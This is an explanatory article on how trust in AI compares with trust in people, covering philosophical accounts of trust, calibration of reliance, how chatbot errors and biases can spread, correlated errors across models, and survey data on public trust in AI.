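# Trust in AI compared with trust in people: how errors and bias spread, and what would justify trust

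## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to depend on AI systems when a mistake would harm them. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers study it, usually by comparing it with trust between people. The practical worry is that people may reject good advice, or accept bad advice, because a machine produced it. Much of the recent work concerns chatbots, which run on large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language.

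Suppose an office manager wants to end a contract with a supplier and asks a colleague how much notice the firm must give. He says thirty days. The contract requires ninety, so the manager misses the deadline and the firm pays for another year. If a chatbot had given her the same answer, the loss would be identical, but she would probably respond differently. She can ask the colleague how he arrived at his answer, and she may feel that he let her down, especially if he never opened the contract. She will remember that he is unreliable on contracts and go on asking him about budgets. With the chatbot, it is much less clear whether anyone let her down, or what she should conclude about its next answer from one wrong answer about a notice period.

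Most psychologists start from a definition of trust written with colleagues in mind. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Three perceived qualities increase this willingness. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is a wish to do the truster good apart from any profit in it, and integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust someone they know nothing about. The colleague in the example may have had benevolence and integrity, but he lacked ability with contracts, and a perceived lack of any one of the three qualities can be enough to undermine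 trust.

Mayer and colleagues also separated trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that makes employees unwilling to bring him any. They also separated the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. When that act consists of using an adviser's output, it is called reliance, whatever one feels or says about the adviser. The manager relied on "thirty days" when she let the real deadline pass, and she would have relied on it just as much if she had disliked her colleague but had no time to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, also treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice of behaviour.

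### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), pointed out that people can go on relying on others they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They now rely on the security guards to frighten poisoners off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. On her account, they no longer rely on other people's good will. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours timed their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them, because only someone who has trusted can be betrayed.

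By that standard, a chatbot looks much more like Kant's morning routine than like a friend. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues that we can rely on AI but not trust it, contrary to the guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which included the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust. He sorts theories of trust into three families, all of which require the truster to have confidence in the other party, believe them competent and be vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet those conditions. "Rational" theories add nothing further and treat trust as a prediction, which Ryan objects is only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears the law. His conduct is predictable, so under a rational theory the women could trust him, which seems wrong. "Affective" theories add that the trusted party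 must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that AI systems can't be, because they feel nothing. "Normative" theories add that it must be appropriate to blame the trusted party. If a self-driving car crashes through a fault in its decision system, he thinks it absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy, and he fears that talk of trustworthy AI encourages manufacturers to do this.

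Ryan confined his case to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, because he regarded anything more general as speculative in 2020. Today's chatbots are far broader, but that alone does not answer him, since his premises concern feeling and responsibility, and a system can handle more tasks without gaining either. His standard for trust is more open to challenge. Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree on the factor. Baier proposed good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. At least one such theory also leaves open the possibility of trusting machines. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*,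 held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe several ways of defending trust in AI. Some defenders credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Others define trust as relying on something without monitoring it, a definition that a machine can easily satisfy. Still others hold that people who say they trust an AI system really trust its designers. *Keep Trusting* proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core. Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that the discussion was continuing.

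Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. They take no stance on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but use this claim to test whether developers are consistent. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be safe because its design prevents it from being an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that its makers cannot then also base its safety on honesty, because only something that people could trust can be honest or dishonest, and that they should speak of reliability instead, as one would for a calculator. Anthropic discusses its Claude models much as if they were persons, so it can speak of honesty and trust without contradicting itself, whether or not it is right to discuss them that way. The philosophers Simion and Kelp disagree about tools. They hold that an artefact's functions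 bring norms with them, and that an artefact that reliably fulfils those norms can be trustworthy without being a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have the kind of obligations that trust requires.

Viehoff (2023) notes that people readily talk of trusting a map application or a phone battery. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They treat the psychological question as separate from the philosophical one, since people trust AI and act on that trust even if doing so is a conceptual mistake. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* sets out a theoretical model in which people who see little agency in a machine focus on its designer, while those who see a lot direct their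 trust at the machine itself and begin to fear that it will betray them.

The dispute matters most for blame and for which reactions to failure are fitting. It matters less for whether people act on wrong answers, since the manager's firm pays for the extra year either way. From here on, trust has the psychologists' meaning, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects things to go well. This definition leaves open whether a machine deserves trust.

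### Trust with the right cause

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines when trust in AI is deserved without appealing to good will. It uses the word "contract" for whatever the user trusts the system to do, such as give correct answers, keep data private or avoid discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

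Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A developer with a large budget might build a system with both an attractive interface and accurate predictions, though neither causes the other. If a user trusts the system because of its looks, her trust is unwarranted even though the system is good, and it would stay the same if the predictions got worse. It would fall if she trusted the system because of its predictions. Jacovi and colleagues propose a three-step test based on this difference, which is to measure trust, change how trustworthy the system really is (by making it worse, improving it, or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

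This is stricter than some everyday uses of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the trusted person really is trustworthy. The user who loves the interface has trust that is well-grounded only by luck, so it fails the causal test. Trust in people can fail the test too. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but their trust cannot have been caused by her having medical training.

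The test is limited because trust can respond to a change in quality only if the user gets some sign of it. If her trust doesn't change when quality does, she may have been swayed by the interface, or she may not have been told which answers were wrong. Trust can also move in the right direction and still be too high or too low throughout. What kinds of evidence could warrant trust in a particular machine is a separate question, and the answer depends on what users can know about its record and reasoning.

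### Ratings, games and changes of mind

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Questionnaires mix questions such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" with others such as "Is ChatGPT reliable?". Everett and colleagues point out that the first question is about trust itself, while the second is about the qualities that might justify it, and that many scales add the two together. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a trust rating also means little when the person giving it already knows the answer or would lose nothing if the AI were wrong. They looked at seven sets of language tasks used to test explanations of AI output, and found only two or three in which the work was laborious for a person and an error would have serious consequences.

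Economists prefer to measure trust by watching people risk money. In a trust game, one player receives a sum and may send some of it to a second player. The experimenter usually promises beforehand to multiply whatever is sent. The second player then decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. Researchers have used AI systems as the second player, but an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so the first player takes a different risk from the one the game was designed to create.

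People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. Everett and colleagues cite work in which people report trusting a system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from each. Neither a survey nor an advice-taking experiment alone would have revealed that mismatch.

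Most experiments on advice use what psychologists call the judge-adviser design. The participant, or judge, answers a question, hears the advice, and answers again. The first answer is essential, because without it nobody can tell whether a participant followed the advice or already agreed with it. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

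If the participant first guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the adviser says 140, and she settles on 120, the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5, because she moved halfway. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. A group can also average 0.5 without anyone compromising, if half copied the adviser and half kept their first guess. Researchers compare these weights between human and machine advisers to look for algorithm aversion, which is a preference for a human over a machine that is as good or better, or its opposite, algorithm appreciation.

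The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the judge. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of *j*² / (*j*² + *a*²), where *j*² is the variance of the judge's errors and *a*² that of the adviser's. A weight of 0.5 is therefore ideal when the two are equally good guessers, but too low when the adviser's variance is half the judge's, which makes the best weight two thirds. The weight on a single question is even less informative because it doesn't depend on the true answer. The participant with the jar moved halfway whether it held 140 sweets or 100.

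### Why calibration takes two numbers

Calibrated reliance means following an adviser when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that use or acceptance alone does not show whether reliance is calibrated, because the same behaviour may be sensible with one system and foolish with another.

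Two hypothetical users, Ada and Ben, each ask a chatbot the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 70 of them right. Each user follows the chatbot's answer 70 times and picks the opposite answer the other 30 times.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 63 (90%) | 49 (70%) |
| Wrong advice followed (of 30) | 7 (23%) | 21 (70%) |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
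| Final answers correct (of 100) | 86 | 58 |

Ada and Ben would seem equally trusting if we counted only how often they followed the chatbot. But Ada answers 16 more questions correctly than the chatbot does. Ben follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, as if he were choosing at random, and would have scored higher, at 70, if he had accepted all of it.

Suppose a share *p* of the advice is right, and a user follows a share *R* of the right advice and a share *W* of the wrong advice. The overall share followed is then *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Many pairs of *R* and *W* give the same total, so a study has to report both. This matters more as machines improve. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer follows it 100 times, and a perfectly calibrated user follows it 95 times. These totals are close, even though the first user accepts all five wrong answers.

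The two rates describe behaviour and leave out motives. Irlenbusch notes that some people resist AI on principle, to protect their own agency or dignity. A low *R* would make them look mistaken about the AI's accuracy. A high *W* can be reasonable too. A user who cannot tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, and knows only that it beats her own guesses, does best to follow it every time, which sets both rates at 100%. She can lower *W* without lowering *R* only if she can see or learn something that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

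## Why a machine's errors could spread further than a person's

When people are unsure of an answer, they often show it without meaning to, by pausing, saying "I think", or correcting themselves halfway through a sentence. In 2023 the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued in *Science* that generative AI models give no such signs, and that this is one of several reasons a model's errors could distort people's beliefs more than human errors do.

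### The argument from psychology

Kidd and Birhane point out that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they judge a source to be confident and knowledgeable, and that even young children learn better from someone who claims to know the subject. An unsure speaker who hesitates seems less confident, so listeners can discount what he says. The chatbots of 2023 wrote equally fluent prose whether they were right or wrong. Kidd and Birhane thought it a mistake to judge AI against the human error rate, because many human errors come with signs of doubt.

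Users also attribute minds to the models. In a 1944 study, people who watched simple animated shapes saw intentions in their movements. Kidd and Birhane expected the same of people using a machine that talks and draws, especially when companies have a financial interest in presenting it as intelligent. Someone who thinks she is talking to a knowledgeable agent will believe what it tells her more quickly.

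Timing makes this worse because people tend to ask a question when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to a new belief. Even a wrong answer settles the uncertainty. Their curiosity then drops, and they no longer weigh later evidence as they would have while undecided. For example, the manager who heard "thirty days" had no further reason to open the contract.

Kidd and Birhane cite work by the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues, who found that the more often people encountered a false statement, the more strongly they believed it, even when it contradicted what they already knew. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. If a company builds one model into a search engine, a phone and a word processor, a user could encounter the same error in all three and may not realise that they share a source.

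When many people use one system, many of them can pick up the same false belief and pass it on to others. If the system's output also reaches the web and then the training data of later models, those models could repeat the error.

The article was a short commentary with no new experiment. Most of its psychological evidence came from studies in which people learned from other people or from statements, with no chatbot involved, so its conclusion about chatbots was a prediction.

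### What has changed since 2023

New models can make the premises about models outdated, but not the premises about human psychology. Kidd and Birhane's claim that generative models had "no uncertainty representations" was too strong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. The models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than the readers' did, and the readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models contained information about their uncertainty that their standard explanations did not convey.

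Models can also state their confidence as a number when asked. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years, which the researchers could check against official life tables. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence when their true chance of success was 52.8%. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence when their true chance was 54.2%, so they were not overconfident on average on that task.

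Few users ask for a percentage, however. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models hedged without being asked. The researchers put 142 factual questions to each model twice, once in full and once with the subject missing, so that a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise answered. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But the models hedged their wrong answers about as rarely when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. None of the five was a leading commercial model, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

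Chatbots can now express doubt, but often do not by default. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Kidd said that some developers were trying to add signals of uncertainty afterwards, but that it was hard to engineer a substitute for a pause or an "um". Such signals can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those introduced by "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The hedges also need to be on the statements that are incorrect. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all the incorrect statements and no others cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and had little effect on acceptance of the correct ones. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them were on incorrect statements. Acceptance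 of the correct statements that the model hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though there were too few cases for the researchers to rule out chance.

### Four factors

One can write the argument as a product:

lasting false beliefs = people reached × error rate × share who accept the error × share never corrected

Wide deployment raises the number of people an error reaches. A confident tone, an appearance of knowledge and good timing raise *W*, the rate at which users follow wrong advice. Lost curiosity and repetition raise the share who are never corrected. The error rate itself depends on the machine, and the psychological findings do not imply that it is higher than a person's.

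Suppose a million people need the answer to the same question. In the invented numbers below, a chatbot is more accurate than a colleague but also more persuasive and harder to correct.

| | One colleague | A million separate colleagues | One chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Share who accept the error | 50% | 50% | 60% |
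| Share never corrected | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Expected lasting false beliefs | 0.25 | 25,000 | 8,400 |

The chatbot misleads far more people than one colleague does, but only a third as many as all the colleagues it replaces do together. We therefore can't tell from reach alone whether people end up with more false beliefs, because that depends on where they would otherwise have gone for an answer.

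The averages in the last row also don't show how the errors are distributed across questions. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, it misleads nobody on 98 questions out of 100 and leaves 420,000 people with the same false belief on each of the other two. If the million colleagues err independently, they mislead about 25,000 people on every question. Those people can discover the error by talking to someone who heard a different answer, which is much harder when everybody has heard the same one.

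The factors can also affect each other. If a machine's error rate halves and its users respond by checking half as often, they may be no better off. Errors may also be most common on obscure questions, where users are least able to notice them.

Each factor requires different evidence. Surveys of use and records from deployed systems show how many people a machine reaches, and audits of its answers show how often it is wrong. Experiments on advice and persuasion measure how readily people accept what it tells them. To learn how many people are never corrected, researchers have to follow users after they receive feedback or lose access to the machine.

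### When everyone repeats one source

The value of a second opinion depends on whether it can be wrong independently of the first. Suppose eleven advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(11 − *k*) ≈ 98.8%

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* advisers are right. This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If all eleven advisers repeat one source that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right only 80% of the time. If they repeat the source on half of the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is right 89.4% of the time.

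Unanimity loses even more of its value as evidence when advisers share a source. Eleven advisers who are each wrong on one question in five would all be wrong together about once in 49 million questions if their errors were independent, but on one question in five if they all relied on the same source. Someone who polls advisers with a shared source sees the same perfect agreement whether they are right or wrong.

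*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. The paper shows that sharing an algorithm can leave its users worse off even without a shock like a pest. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to take the next name on the same list. If they rank separately, the second firm uses its own ranking and may find someone whom the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the rankings, some algorithms are accurate enough that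 each firm gains by adopting them whatever the other does, yet both firms would do better if neither adopted them. The result depends on firms competing for candidates. Two people who ask about notice periods do not compete for the answer, so a more accurate source cannot harm them in quite this way.

### How often different models make the same mistake

People can choose among many chatbots, but this helps less when the chatbots make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors,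 as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable.

Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice sets a low bar, because some wrong options are tempting to anybody. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to allow for difficulty. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of a hundred human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged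 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine models was right on 72% of the items, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

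Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors were also correlated, though less than the models' errors. But the comparison favours people, because the human majority's answer was treated as the right one. Models that shared a defensible minority reading would have been counted as sharing an error.

Open questions are a more realistic test than multiple-choice ones because chatbot users seldom provide a list of options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of them, every model failed on the same ten.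 The models may not have given the same wrong answer, which is what would mislead a user who checks one chatbot against another.

Invented names are better evidence that models share errors, because a model could invent almost anything. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looked at code in the Rust programming language that called software components that do not exist. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. *HalluScore* (2026) found that the questions on which two models from the same family invented facts could overlap by up to 69.8%. GPT-5, a stronger model, often overlapped with others by less than 35%. It also invented facts on fewer questions, so the low overlap does not necessarily contradict the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

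Shared errors limit what a user can gain by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on a multiple-choice benchmark. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Asking one chatbot repeatedly doesn't help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) drew fifty answers to each question and found that agreement among them was only a weak sign of correctness, and that the most consistent leading model was also overconfident. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' difficulties from tutoring conversations agreed with each other much more than with the human experts' consensus.

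### Reasons to expect less harm

A shared source can be more accurate than a majority of independent advisers. If all eleven advisers repeat one source that is right 99% of the time, they do better than they would by judging independently, when their majority is right 98.8% of the time. Few people consult eleven advisers. With three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, so a chatbot that is right 90% of the time already does slightly better. Whatever helps an accurate machine's errors take hold, such as its confident tone and its presence on every phone, also helps its far more numerous right answers, including those that correct a user's mistakes. This argument relies on average accuracy, however. A source that is right 99% of the time overall may be much worse on one subject, and its users may have no way of knowing which.

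People's errors are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which defends monoculture, although one of them had warned about it in 2021. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so a candidate whom one manager misjudges is likely to meet the same bias elsewhere. They also argue that one system could pool everybody's information. In their simulations of hiring, firms that shared the average of all their separate estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used their own, and firms that shared a single estimate without averaging did worst. But averaging helped because the simulated firms' errors were independent, and language models' errors mostly are not. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one. Among models of similar quality,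 though, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Competition may also limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result in which self-interested firms reach an outcome at least half as good as the best possible one, and they expect the loss to be much smaller than half outside unusual cases. People who ask chatbots for facts have a weaker incentive to look elsewhere, since they may never learn that an answer was wrong.

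Broadcasters and newspapers have long been able to give millions of people the same false report, and search engines can put the same misleading page at the top of everyone's results. But a broadcast is public, so rivals and experts can hear the mistake and object to it, and a search engine usually shows several sources side by side. A chatbot often gives a single answer in a private conversation, where nobody else can notice if it is wrong.

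Reaching many people also does not guarantee that a model's errors will spread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but part of the models' correlation would arise between any two cautious forecasters, because an event that surprises one also surprises the other. He also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, he detected no separate influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The human forecasters were also more accurate than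 any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, people had tended to err on the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The evidence is thin because it covers only five topics. If the finding holds up, the greater danger would be that chatbots confirm common errors that a colleague might have challenged, rather than that they introduce new ones.

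The strongest practical advantage of a shared machine is that its developer can repair it centrally. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm. Every later user benefits from a repair, whereas people who are mistaken have to be corrected individually. But repairing the model does nothing for the people it has already misled, and experiments suggest that they can keep making its errors after they stop using it. Kidd told Scientific American that police officials in Santa Cruz, California, which banned predictive policing software in 2020, may have absorbed the software's biases after years of using it. A newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, but a chatbot's developer would have to find everyone who had received the wrong answer and tell them.

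## What people say they trust: surveys

A chatbot's errors will spread further if people believe what it tells them, and about half of American adults say they have at least some trust in information from AI. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025: "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Five percent said they had a lot of trust, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none at all.

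People who use AI more also trust it more. Among those who used it daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC took this as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other. One survey can't establish that, because people who distrusted AI from the start may have avoided it.

Whether 50% is high or low depends on how much people trust the alternatives, and NORC's question covered only AI.

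### Doctors, journalists and chatbots

In October 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 US adults about seven sources of health information, including both people and chatbots (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). Respondents rated each source they had ever used. The table gives the share of each source's users who called its information extremely or very accurate, and the share who called it extremely or very convenient to get.

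| Source | Highly accurate | Highly convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 49% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 59% |
| Government health agencies | 25% | 23% |
| People with a similar health issue | 22% | 28% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 48% |
| News organisations and journalists | 13% | 28% |
| Social media | 7% | 40% |

Respondents rated chatbots far below doctors for accuracy, but close to fellow patients and slightly above journalists. Whether Americans trust people more than AI on health therefore depends on which people. Among chatbot users, 58% called the information "somewhat" accurate.

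Different groups of people rated health providers and chatbots. Almost everyone gets some health information from doctors and other providers, so the 65% is close to the share of the whole public. But the 59% of adults who never got any from a chatbot did not rate one. They probably include many of the people who distrust chatbots most, so chatbots would probably have scored lower in a poll of everyone. Among people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users.

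In surveys about news, more people trust journalists than chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37% of people across 48 markets trust the news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Press Gazette reported from the same survey that about a fifth trust answers from AI chatbots, and only 6% do in the UK. Again, users are more positive. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, so most of those who gave an opinion don't regularly use chatbots for news.

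These rankings can both be right, since the surveys covered different countries and different tasks. When a survey asks about trust in "AI", each respondent has to imagine the task, and even the technology. Another Pew study, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% named them. Another 8% thought of robots or science fiction, and 7% thought of images and videos.

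The same ambiguity affects the broadest international figures. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 countries. It surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, and more than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 46% were willing. Some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot, and others of software that screens job applications. Their answers are also almost two years old, and many more people have used a chatbot since.

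### More use without more confidence

In the February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. Pew had changed the question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

Confidence in the companies behind AI did not rise with use. In both years, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. It fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, but rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the government more than the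 technology.

People can also expect AI to do harm and still believe its answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although they use chatbots more. In NORC's survey, 52% of that age group expected AI to make society worse, yet 55% had at least some trust in the information it provides. Someone who fears losing her job to AI has no particular reason to doubt what a chatbot says about how vaccines work.

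### Between friends and strangers

Surveys can also compare trust in AI with trust in different personal relationships. For *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) recruited 289 people in China and 288 in the United States, all aged 18 to 50, through online survey platforms. Participants rated various people, "embodied" AI (which has a physical form, such as a robot vacuum cleaner) and "disembodied" AI (such as a chatbot) on a scale from 1 ("very untrustworthy") to 5 ("very trustworthy").

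| Average rating | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

In both countries, AI ranked below the people closest to the participants and well above strangers. The Chinese participants also trusted both kinds of AI more than ordinary friends. The Americans trusted disembodied AI about as much as ordinary friends, and the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

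The two groups rated other people almost identically, but the Chinese participants rated AI about 0.6 points higher than the Americans did. Some of that difference may come from education. About 96% of the Chinese sample had at least an undergraduate education, compared with 71% of the American sample. NORC found that trust in information from AI rises with education in the United States, from 41% of people with a high school education or less to 61% of those with a bachelor's degree.

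Zhang and colleagues also found that Chinese participants with a stronger general tendency to trust people placed more trust in both other humans and embodied AI. In the United States, that tendency did not explain trust in AI, but participants who were more willing to take financial risks trusted both kinds of AI more. The researchers concluded that Chinese participants probably judged embodied AI partly as they would judge a person, while Americans treated all AI as a tool.

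The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the ranking. Four questions measured the general tendency to trust, and the Americans' answers were barely consistent. They scored 0.26 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The Chinese score was 0.72. The link may therefore be missing from the American data because the questions measured the tendency poorly. When the researchers allowed for how often participants used AI, the American results remained, but several Chinese results disappeared, including an association between having been deceived in the past and trusting AI less. That check could include only 146 of the Chinese participants, so the smaller sample may be the reason.

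The categories were also confusing. The instructions listed household smart speakers as embodied AI but Tmall Genie, Alibaba's smart speaker, as disembodied. Participants may also have meant different things by "trustworthy" when they applied it to a brother and to a chatbot.

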